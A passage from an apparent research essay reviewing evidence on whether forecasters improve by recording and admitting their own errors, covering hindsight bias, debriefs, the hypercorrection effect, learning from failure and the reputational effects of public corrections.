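The successful courses are more like one another than like the habit of admitting small errors. They are short, and people take them before they start forecasting. They mostly teach techniques to use while forming a judgement, such as looking up a base rate, averaging several estimates or writing down an objection. The benefit appears at once, and in the tournament it did not grow with experience. The benefit of a skill built through many small corrections should instead start small and grow.

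None of these trials assigned some people to keep correcting their own reasoning and others not to. The course included post-mortems in two seasons, but they were one of ten items, so their effect can't be separated from that of the other nine. The games gave players personal feedback once. Everyone in the tournament received scores for years and decided for themselves how to respond.

A proper test would give everybody the same course, the same questions and the same scoring. After each question closed, half of the forecasters would write down any fault in how they had reached their forecast, or "no fault" if they found none. The other half would spend the same amount of time writing about what had happened in the news. Both groups would then forecast new questions, and the researchers would compare their first forecasts.

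A trial of whether writing down faults improves forecasts would have to be fairly large. The course improved scores by about 0.3 standard deviations in the last two seasons. Researchers need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If writing down faults helped half as much as the course did, they would need about 700 per group. The tournament's groups of solo forecasters had between 97 and 205 people.

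## Experiments on learning from one's own errors

Nobody appears to have run a trial of writing down reasoning errors, and the closest experiments each lack part of what such a trial would need.

In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), people forecast what an opponent would do, worked through an exercise that broke the problem into parts, and could then revise their forecasts. About 69% kept their original number. The others became modestly more accurate, but only on the questions they had just been thinking about. The Monkey Cage's *Experimental Analysis* (2012), a post on a political science blog, describes an experiment in which 308 people forecast share prices, unemployment, oil prices and the US president's approval rating for four weeks. Each week, people in one randomly chosen group saw how far off they had been the week before, but nobody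 asked them to look for a cause.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month experiment in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that held some forecasters accountable for their results, some for their reasoning and some for both. Those accountable for results forecast more accurately than those accountable for reasoning. This mildly suggests that attention to reasoning may not improve accuracy by itself, although defending one's reasoning to a judge is different from looking for faults in it.

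The Good Judgment Project's written comments could supply weaker evidence. Karvetski and colleagues looked for sixty patterns in first explanations. The closest to admitting an error is "Updating", which covers changing or affirming a forecast but not admitting that it was badly reasoned. Scoring 55,463 explanations cost about $400, so at the same price, adding a pattern for admissions and scoring the roughly 250,000 comments that aren't common stock phrases would cost about $1,800. The result would still be a correlation, since people who write admissions may differ from people who don't.

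All the other evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from tasks that look little like forecasting.

### Why mistakes go unnoticed

Knowing how things turned out makes it harder to notice a reasoning error, and so to admit it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about episodes such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the episode had ended and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People gave a higher probability to whichever ending he had reported, even when the report was false. The reported ending also changed which facts seemed relevant to them, and they were largely unaware of this. When he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, they overestimated what they would have known.

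This is hindsight bias, and the same year Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that it affects people's memory of their own forecasts. They asked students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Tetlock's experts on the Soviet Union, whose memories were off by 31 points, misremembered their forecasts in much the same way over a longer period.

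Hindsight bias can cause two opposite mistakes. After an event happens, a forecaster who remembers her 30% forecast as 45% thinks she did better than she did, so she sees less error to admit. But a forecaster who looks back at the clues and thinks they obviously pointed to the result may admit an error she never made.

People who remember their forecasts correctly can still avoid concluding that they reasoned badly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and listed how they defended themselves when events contradicted their forecasts. The table applies six of these defences to the log-keeper, supposing she gave a mayor an 80% chance of losing and the mayor won.

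| Defence | What she might say | What she would need to have written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Almost right | "Two hundred votes would have changed it" | How close she expected the vote to be |
| Just wrong on timing | "The mayor will lose next time" | A deadline |
| Outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen the flood" | How far her number allowed for surprises |
| Conditions not met | "I assumed the main rival would stay in the race" | That assumption |
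| The right mistake | "Better too worried than too relaxed" | A forecast kept separate from any warning |
| Unlikely things happen | "I did say there was a 20% chance of this" | Enough other 80% forecasts to compare |

Any of these might be true, and the last is what a good forecaster should say after a single miss. Tetlock was suspicious because the experts used such arguments unevenly. Those whose forecasts came true rarely said they had almost been wrong. He also had experts state in advance how much a given outcome ought to change their minds. Those who turned out to be wrong changed their minds less than they had said they should.

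The log-keeper can run the first of these tests on herself. If she writes "almost right" beside six of her misses, she should also find some hits that were almost wrong. If she finds none, she is probably making excuses for some of the misses.

### What a written log can and cannot prevent

Writing down a dated number solves the memory problem, because she can't remember 30% as 45% when the page says 30%. Writing down a deadline and her assumptions also removes several of the excuses in the table, or at least makes them checkable. One of the sixty patterns, "Conditions to Update", covers people who say in advance what would make them change their forecast. Writing those conditions down makes them much harder to reinterpret months later.

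A forecaster's written reasons are a less accurate record than her numbers. Karvetski and colleagues point out that people leave out reasoning they can't easily put into words or don't have time to write down, and that some written explanations are made up afterwards. If a forecaster settled on 80% because the mayor seemed tired in an interview, but then wrote three sentences about the budget, she will look for faults in the budget argument when she reviews her forecast.

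The log also does not correct the hindsight bias that Fischhoff originally found. When the forecaster rereads her notes knowing that the mayor won, the line about a weak opponent will look like the clue she should have followed, and lines that might have stood out if the mayor had lost will seem unimportant. In later work, Fischhoff found that warning people about the bias did little to reduce it. He and Paul Slovic had more success when they asked people to explain how the opposite result could have happened. Similarly, writing a reason against one's answer reduced overconfidence in experiments by Koriat and colleagues.

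She could also give a friend twenty old entries with the outcomes removed and ask for the faults in each, so that the outcomes can't influence the friend's judgment. Doing this herself is harder, but she could mark faults a month after each forecast, while most of the questions are still open.

### Training that encourages errors

The most direct evidence that making errors can help people learn comes from error management training, which Michael Frese and others developed mostly for teaching people to use software. Trainees explore a program with little step-by-step guidance, and the trainer tells them that errors are a natural and useful part of learning. Studies usually compare this training with a course that walks people through the correct steps so that they make few errors.

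Nina Keith and Frese combined 24 such studies in a 2008 meta-analysis. Error training improved performance by 0.44 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainee from an error course would beat one from a comparison course about 62% of the time.

The effect varied widely around this average. During training, people who were encouraged to make errors did slightly worse than the others (−0.15 standard deviations), and their advantage appeared only in tests afterwards (0.56). It was small on tests that resembled the training (0.20) and large on tests that required people to adapt what they had learned to a new kind of problem (0.80). Advocates of small corrections hope for this kind of transfer, and the result suggests that a forecaster shouldn't give up on the habit because her first few months of scores are poor.

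But errors are much easier to learn from in a spreadsheet than in an election forecast. A wrong formula gives a wrong total every time, and the trainee sees it within seconds and can try something else straight away. A forecaster who skips the base rate may still be right, and if she is wrong she can't run the election again. The courses compared also differ in how much people explore, as well as in how they treat errors. Keith and Frese concluded that both elements helped, so the whole 0.44 can't be credited to a relaxed attitude towards mistakes.

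Some researchers have gone further, reporting that deliberately writing a wrong answer, with the right one in view, improves memory for the right one. *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* describes two attempts to reproduce this result, both unsuccessful.

### Structured reviews

The US Army has used after-action reviews, also called debriefs, for decades. A typical review covers what people expected, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or roughly 25%, compared with a control condition. The average effect was about the same for individuals as for teams, and in simulations as in real work.

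Muñoz and colleagues (2022) report that a second meta-analysis, by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur, found an even larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations. By the same bell-curve calculation, someone who had a review would beat someone who hadn't about 68% of the time using the first meta-analysis's estimate and 71% using the second's. The tournament's forecasting course had an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations in the last two seasons, so someone who took it would beat someone who hadn't about 58% of the time.

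These are the best numbers in favour of reviewing one's own performance, but it's doubtful that they apply to a private log. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count something as a debrief only if people take an active part, its purpose is to improve rather than judge, it deals with specific events, and it draws on more than one source of information. They cite keeping a diary as an example of what they excluded. The log-keeper's notes meet the first three conditions. Her resolved forecasts supply some outside information, but only about what happened in the election, whereas a video of a failed resuscitation shows a doctor what she did wrong.

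QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's findings by an American centre for research on the child welfare workforce, reports that reviews generally work better with objective records such as video than with memory alone. For individuals, reviews work best when an expert in the subject leads them, and records then matter less. Reviews of more than 20 minutes help individuals more than teams. So a monthly conversation with someone who knows city politics is closer to what the research supports than a daily line in a notebook.

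The tasks in these studies also differ from forecasting. The participants were mostly soldiers, doctors and trainees reviewing exercises in which a good action usually leads to a good result. A team that reviews a simulated emergency can usually tell which step failed, while forecasters often can't tell where they went wrong. Some studies also measured performance by participants' ratings of themselves. These limitations don't make the findings wrong.

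### Errors people were sure about

Research on memory supports Yudkowsky's view that large mistakes teach more. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence in each answer, see the right answers, and later retake the test. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that people were most likely to correct the wrong answers they had been most confident about, although the researchers had expected these to be the hardest to correct. This result is now called the hypercorrection effect.

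Other researchers have repeated it many times. In *"A" for Effort*, participants again corrected significantly more of their high-confidence errors than of their low-confidence ones. *Memory and truth* reports a correlation of 0.29 between confidence and later correction, on a scale from −1 to 1. This means that when two errors differed in both confidence and whether the person later corrected them, the corrected error was the one held with more confidence about 65% of the time.

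One common explanation is that people pay more attention when an answer surprises them. Another is that people are usually most confident about subjects they know well, so the right answer is already partly familiar. Butterfield and Metcalfe's results also fit the second explanation, since participants who came up with both their old error and the right answer at the retest nearly always recognised which was right. If surprise explains the learning, any badly wrong forecast is a good chance to learn, but if familiarity explains it, a surprised forecaster who knows little about the subject may learn no more than usual.

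Hypercorrection also concerns errors made with high confidence, which don't necessarily have large consequences or reflect a broader fault in a person's thinking. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia has made a very small mistake. Learning that the answer is Canberra corrects that one fact but doesn't teach her to doubt the next fact she feels certain about, a skill that calibration training also failed to teach.

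*Memory and truth* also tested misleading feedback, which resembles forecasting more closely because a good forecast can fail. When participants had answered correctly, the researchers sometimes showed them a false answer as if it were feedback. For these items, the link between confidence and accepting the new answer was weaker (0.11) and not distinguishable from zero. The difference between this and the 0.29 for true feedback could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that people treat the two kinds of feedback differently.

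### When failure teaches less

Some recent experiments suggest instead that people learn less from being wrong than from being right. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, ran five studies with 1,674 participants. Participants guessed the answer to a question with two options, such as which of two symbols in an invented script stands for an animal, and then learned whether they were right. Either result revealed the answer, because there were only two options. Later they answered a related question, such as which symbol stands for a non-living object.

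According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Fishbach works, telemarketers who were told that their answers to customer service questions were right got 62% of later questions right, while those told that their answers were wrong got 48%. Guessing would give 50%, so the telemarketers apparently learned nothing from failure. With the symbols, the figures were 80% and 59%.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem. They cite two further findings as support. People told they were wrong later remembered fewer of their own answers than people who got no feedback. People who watched somebody else answer learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes.

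*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, published in the same journal, raises a serious objection to the scoring, which treats people who learned nothing differently depending on what they had been told. Suppose a participant guesses that the left symbol is the animal, ignores the feedback, and is later asked for the non-living object. If she sticks to her first guess, she will choose the right-hand symbol, which counts as correct if that guess was correct and as an error if it was wrong.

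This objection could explain the whole gap between the two groups in the symbols experiment. Suppose that 39% of people learned the answer, whichever feedback they got, and that the rest ignored the feedback and stuck to their first idea 67% of the time. The success group would then score 80% (39% + 61% × 0.67) and the failure group 59% (39% + 61% × 0.33). These match the published figures, even though the calculation assumes that people learned equally well from success and failure. The objection could also explain the result for people who watched others, as they had made no guess of their own to stick to.

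*Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently”* argues that this kind of consistency requires people to think they should stick with their first intuition even after learning it was wrong, and that people in the original task had no reason to think so. Sticking to a first idea also doesn't easily explain why people who failed remembered fewer of their answers. Still, the commentary's experiment produced the same gap without any feedback, so the symbols task is a poor measure of how much people learn from failure.

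The gap is easy to reproduce. Gok and Fyfe (2022), in *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, found average scores of 94% after success and 72% after failure among 203 students. In a second experiment with 324 people, the gap was much smaller, 73% to 65%. Both failure groups did better than guessing. People who failed did not report a greater blow to their self-esteem than people who succeeded, so the study doesn't support the idea that hurt pride causes the gap.

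The gap between learning from success and learning from failure also shrinks under some conditions. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) repeated the task with 520 people. When participants earned 50 cents for each right answer on the test, those given success feedback scored 1.23 standard deviations higher than those given failure feedback. When others started with two dollars and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer, which pays the same for the same score, the gap fell to 0.26 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. The gap narrowed partly because people learned more after failure and partly because they learned less after success.

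In their second experiment, the gap shrank from 0.71 to 0.31 when people saw the correct answer after each guess, although this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.084). *Learning from failure* (2024), with six experiments and 1,306 people, again found that people generally learned less from failure. But the gap disappeared when the task followed a rule and the researchers briefly explained it after the feedback. On some new material, people who had failed did better than those who had succeeded.

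This last result is probably the most useful to the log-keeper. From "The mayor won" she learns that she was on the wrong side, much as she would from "incorrect". "Only one sitting mayor in ten loses" is closer to the rule. If she looks up something that would have improved the forecast each time she reviews a miss, she gives herself the kind of instruction that helped participants learn as much from failure as from success in the experiment.

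*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) finds that people learn more from worked examples containing errors when they get an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, in *You Think Failure is Hard?*, recommend that people think about their own failures as if they had happened to someone else, or use them to advise others. In one of the experiments they review, high school students who gave advice to younger students later earned higher grades than a control group. A forecaster could similarly learn from someone else's errors by swapping logs with a friend, though she would not have made those admissions herself.

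### Ten forecasts at 70%

In most of these experiments, each question has a right answer that the person should have given. Forecasts usually have no such answer, which is the biggest obstacle to applying the results to forecasting. Suppose the log-keeper gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, and three of them don't happen. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If 70% was the true chance in each case, no other number would have improved her expected score of 0.42 (on the 0 to 2 scale).

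She nevertheless treats the three failures as mistakes and looks for what went wrong. The first relied on an anonymous source, the second fell just after a public holiday, and the third involved a first-time candidate. She decides to forecast 40% instead of 70% whenever she sees one of these warning signs.

If none of the three signs matters, and each turns up independently in a third of her later questions, about 70% of those questions will have at least one. Her 40% forecasts will then come true 70% of the time, and her average score will worsen from 0.42 to about 0.55, even though each lesson sounded sensible and she admitted each error honestly. She would do better to forecast 50% on every question.

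A cruder correction is just as bad. If she takes 10 points off all her 70% forecasts after each failure, three failures will lower them to 40%, with an expected score of 0.60. Even if her forecasts are sound, ten forecasts at 70% have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure for her to correct, and a 62% chance of producing three or more.

She may have made some real mistakes. Suppose one in five of her 70% forecasts contains a reasoning error, and the events in those cases actually have a 50% chance. The averages over a hundred forecasts are as follows.

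| | Event happened | Event didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts | 56 | 24 |
| Faulty forecasts | 10 | 10 |

Only 10 of the 34 failures contain a reasoning error. If she blames her reasoning for every failure, she will draw 24 false lessons and 10 true ones. She will also miss half of her reasoning errors, because they occurred in forecasts that succeeded.

A failure is more likely to come from a faulty forecast when she was more confident. If she makes 100 forecasts at 95% and one in five is again faulty, this time with a true chance of 70%, about four sound forecasts and six faulty ones will fail. Faulty forecasts then make up 60% of the failures, compared with 29% before. This is a reason to review confident misses first, independent of memory or surprise. Even at this confidence level, about 14 of the 20 faulty forecasts will come true.

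Studies of whether people learn by thinking about how they could have done better have had mixed results, possibly because some tasks involve chance. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe an experiment in which people who did this after solving anagrams improved on the next set. In another, people played the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, but players who thought about how they could have done better were less likely to work this out.

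A player who fails to solve an anagram has usually missed something. In the Monty Hall game, switching is the right choice but loses one time in three, about as often as a sound 70% forecast fails, and a player who switches and loses can easily imagine that she should have stayed.

Reviewing successes as well as failures would help forecasters find faults in forecasts that came true. In a 2005 study, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi tested this kind of review with soldiers on navigation exercises. Those who reviewed both their successes and their failures after each day improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. A soldier can usually trace a wrong turn on the map, so the study doesn't show that forecasters would find their faults as easily. But the log-keeper could copy the method by picking entries at random, whatever their outcome, and checking whether she had looked up how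 often such things happen.

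## What people gain and lose by admitting errors in public

Keeping a private log of mistakes takes a forecaster a few minutes a week. If she publishes it, she also has to deal with readers' reactions, and she will probably stop if they are bad. Being wrong may hurt her reputation even if she never mentions it, so the harm from admitting an error is only the damage beyond that.

### When everyone already knows

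Scientists face the choice of whether to admit an error when another laboratory repeats one of their studies and does not find the same effect. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that a laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding, and had published and blogged about the failure. Half imagined that the finding was their own, and half that it was somebody else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either admitted the error online or insisted that the effect was real.

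The scientists rated the damage on fifteen items, such as whether people would suspect bad research practices or avoid working with the person. Those who imagined their own finding predicted what others would think of them, while the rest gave their own opinion of the other scientist. Scores ran from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

| | Admits the error | Doesn't admit it |
|---|---|---|
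| What scientists expected others to think of them | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| What scientists thought of somebody else | 2.09 | 2.38 |

The scientists expected to be judged much more harshly for a failed replication than they judged a colleague for one, by an average of 0.63 points, or about one standard deviation. They expected admitting the error to make almost no difference to how others saw them, but they thought better of a colleague who admitted one, by about half a standard deviation. Their one specific fear was that an admission would make people more suspicious of their other work, but those judging a colleague tended to be slightly less suspicious after an admission.

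Some of the gap may come from people describing themselves as kinder than they are. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledge that their participants, mostly psychologists and many of them recruited through Twitter, may have reported what they felt they should think. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* also cites survey research suggesting that scientists' fears about failed replications may be well founded. But that research concerns the harm from being wrong, which an admission could still reduce even if the harm is large.

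### Backing down

*The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) reports on a real pitch competition in which 84 entrepreneurs presented their businesses to investors, who questioned them and sometimes disputed their claims. Only 20 entrepreneurs changed their position. Their odds of reaching the final were almost six times those of the 64 who held firm, which works out to 11 finalists from each group.

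Better entrepreneurs may simply recognise a good point sooner, and investors may enjoy winning an argument. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s in which people who conceded a brief argument impressed the person who had persuaded them but lost standing with onlookers.

In an online experiment by John and colleagues, 311 people read about an entrepreneur who had forgotten labour costs, which made his projected profits 5% too high. Some read that he corrected the plan, and others that he insisted it was right. Those who read that he corrected it were more willing to send him to the next round (4.95 against 3.45 on a 7-point scale). They also rated him more intelligent but less confident.

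The researchers then tested whether people anticipate this. Participants took a position on why indigenous people in Chile had refused an electricity company's offers for their land, then read an interview that contradicted it. They predicted how a stranger would see them if they changed their minds or didn't, and a separate group rated people who had done one or the other.

| | Intelligence: changed / held firm | Confidence: changed / held firm |
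|---|---|---|
| What people expected | 4.63 / 3.98 | 3.75 / 4.85 |
| What observers thought | 5.10 / 3.74 | 4.61 / 5.54 |

People were about right in expecting a loss of roughly one point in apparent confidence, but the gain in apparent intelligence was twice what they had expected.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the audience and on the reason for changing one's mind. When participants chose between two people, one of whom had changed his mind in a debate, 73% preferred him as an engineer but only 49% as a motivational speaker. In another of the experiments, people who changed their view on whether the death penalty deters crime looked more intelligent if they had responded to a research finding and less intelligent if they had responded to someone else's opinion.

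John and colleagues think people hold firm mainly to save face, but the evidence for that is thinner. When 816 people knew strangers would rate their decision, 56% changed their position if one stranger would see it and 51% if twenty would. They report this effect as significant, but in their statistical model all of it comes from one of two groups that were earning different bonuses. Across the whole sample, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

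Another reason for caution is that one of the paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in May 2025, as GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). According to The Daily Beast's *Harvard fires star business professor Francesca Gino for faking her findings*, a university investigation found that she had manipulated data in at least four studies. That doesn't show anything wrong with this study, and the researchers posted its data for others to check, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on these results alone.

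If these findings hold up, they suggest how readers might react to a forecast that keeps changing. A weather service that moves its chance of rain on Saturday from 40% to 55% to 35% may look unsure to people who wanted a firm answer, and competent to people who can see that each change followed new data. This is a guess, because the participants judged a single reversal, not a series of small changes. Still, the log-keeper loses nothing by publishing the reason for each new number. She could also note whether she changed it because of new information or a mistake in her earlier reasoning.

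### Errors that nobody else has noticed

In all these experiments, someone else had already exposed the error or at least challenged the claim. But nobody would know that the log-keeper forgot a base rate unless she told them.

The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to state publicly that they had lost confidence in their own published findings. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effect she had published. To take part, researchers had to have lost confidence in a study's main result because of a problem with its theory or methods, and they had to take responsibility for the error. Losing confidence because other people couldn't repeat the study didn't count.

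The call drew about 4,700 page views and a warm public response. It received statements about six studies in its first eight months, and seven more after the organisers posted a draft of their paper. Other researchers had cited the thirteen articles 1,559 times in total.

Seven of the statements described some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that work. Simine Vazire wrote that, in an article with 740 citations, she had chosen the results that made the most striking contrast. In Julia Strand's study, a programming error had slowed the timer in one condition and produced the whole effect. Richard Lucas had dropped participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still found that reasonable, but realised that he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as he hoped. Forecasters who review only their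 misses have a similar problem, because they don't look for errors in the forecasts that came out right.

The organisers also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but the loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of those cases. About 12% of all respondents, or roughly 38 people, had a case that met the project's conditions on responsibility. That is about three times the number of statements the project received. The comparison is rough, because the respondents were not a representative sample, some worked outside psychology and many may never have heard of the project.

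Those who had kept quiet could give several reasons.

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried how others would see it | 24% |

Worry about reputation came last among the reasons given. People may understate it, even anonymously, but the other reasons are believable. Rohrer and colleagues stress that a correction takes time that could go into new research, and that journals often make it hard. Much of the burden is effort, which a forecaster can reduce by writing one line in a log she already keeps. Doubt is harder to remove, because she will often be unsure whether a miss was bad luck or bad reasoning, and a public statement seems to require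 more certainty than a private note.

People who don't admit an error may still learn from it. In *Status and Changing your Mind*, a blogger describes defending an old belief to the end of a conversation and only later acting on the new one, and has often seen other people do the same. The blogger considers this a fault because it leaves the other person thinking that the argument was wasted. It may still work perfectly well for the person who changed their mind.

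### A public list of mistakes

Scott Alexander records his errors on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page, which has 57 numbered entries dated from 2013 to 2023, a couple of them jokes. The list is for times when he was "fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post". He leaves out typos, most slips in his collections of links, and failed predictions.

The errors vary widely in size. He once passed on a hoax about radar detector detector detector detectors. He also withdrew a whole post arguing that technological progress hadn't slowed since 1970, and said that one of his theories about psychedelic drugs was "maximally wrong". In each of the first four entries he noted how the mistake affected his conclusion. One reversed it, one weakened it, one strengthened it, and one was in a post in which he had only asked a question. This is an excellent habit, though he kept it up only occasionally.

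Two entries show how hard it is to decide what belongs on such a list. Alexander had given 60–40 odds that the drug fluvoxamine treats COVID, and later studies found that it doesn't. He listed this but noted that it wasn't exactly a mistake. Michael Shellenberger, a candidate for governor of California, objected to how Alexander had described his policies, and in June 2022 Alexander apologised for misdescribing them. A year later Alexander read Shellenberger's book, decided that the original description had been right, and withdrew the apology.

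The list can't show whether Alexander has become more accurate. It has three entries from 2020, ten from 2022 and five from 2023. He may have become more careful after 2022, or written less about subjects where his readers are experts. Three of the entries from 2022 and 2023 concern his writing on the drug ivermectin, largely because one critic, Alexandros Marinos, examined it in detail. To measure improvement, a reader would need to know how many claims he made each year, how difficult they were and how closely people checked them. Scored forecasts, compared with other people's on the same questions, would provide most of this information.

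Publishing forecasts and their results lets other people catch scoring mistakes that someone marking a private log might miss. Alexander announced that he had won a bet about AI-generated images, but retracted the claim after Edwin Chen surveyed more people and found that they disagreed with Alexander's reading of the pictures. He had also marked a prediction about hate crimes as true until a commenter showed that he had used only part of the figures.

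### Answering for reasons or for results

People can judge a forecaster's reasoning if she explains her mistakes in public, and her results if she publishes her scores. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a tournament experiment that tested these two kinds of accountability separately and together, and gives some idea of the effects of each.

The researchers trained 1,850 people with the CHAMPS KNOW course, then randomly assigned them to the three groups. Those held accountable for their reasoning got a monthly score. Half of the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, including frequent updating, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.

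When the researchers averaged the forecasts in each group, the Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale were 0.28 for results, 0.30 for both and 0.33 for reasoning. Differences between individuals were much smaller. Individuals in the results group did no better than those in the reasoning group on early-season questions, but they did better on later ones. This is one of the few signs in the tournament data that people learned from one question to the next. Scores may explain the improvement more than accountability does, because the results group saw new Brier scores about three times a month, whereas the reasoning group learned the outcomes but didn't get its Brier scores until the season ended.

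The reasoning group's explanations did help other people. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the results group's, and the average change improved accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. A public log may therefore help its readers more than its writer. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally didn't improve judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse.

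### Buying credit with small admissions

If admitting an error makes people look honest and intelligent, someone could admit harmless errors for that reason and not mention the large ones. The entrepreneur in John and colleagues' study gained 1.5 points on a seven-point scale by correcting a 5% error. He had nothing to hide, but someone with a hopeless business could have made the same correction.

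Rohrer and colleagues suggest that a public admission can be a credible signal of caring about the truth because it may harm the person who makes it. By the same logic, an admission that risks little is weak evidence. Suppose that half of all commentators are honest, and that 90% of the honest ones and 80% of the others would admit a trivial slip. A reader who sees such an admission should raise their estimate of the chance that the commentator is honest only from 50% to 53%. If 60% of the honest ones and 5% of the others would admit that their best-known claim was wrong, a reader who sees that admission should raise the estimate from 50% to 92%.

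To avoid trivial admissions, the Loss-of-Confidence Project accepted statements only from researchers who doubted the main result of their own study. The log-keeper could similarly ask once a year which of her most-used assumptions has done worst.

Readers can rarely tell whether someone is conceding too little. In 2021 Alexander wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration had delayed approval of a fish-oil treatment for babies by about 20 years and that thousands had died. He later corrected this, saying that the delay was about five years from the first serious campaign for approval, that some of it wasn't the agency's fault, and that the deaths he could be confident about were probably at least a few dozen. He still called the delay outrageous. Several critics, some of whom he trusts, said he was fixing details to protect his conclusion, which is the evasion Yudkowsky describes in his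 post on saying "oops". Alexander replied that the problem was the agency's procedures, which it had followed.

He may be right, since a system can be bad whether it kills dozens or thousands of people. But the number of deaths helped make the original post persuasive. He also didn't say how sure he was of his conclusion before or after the corrections, so readers couldn't tell how much the corrections had lowered his confidence.
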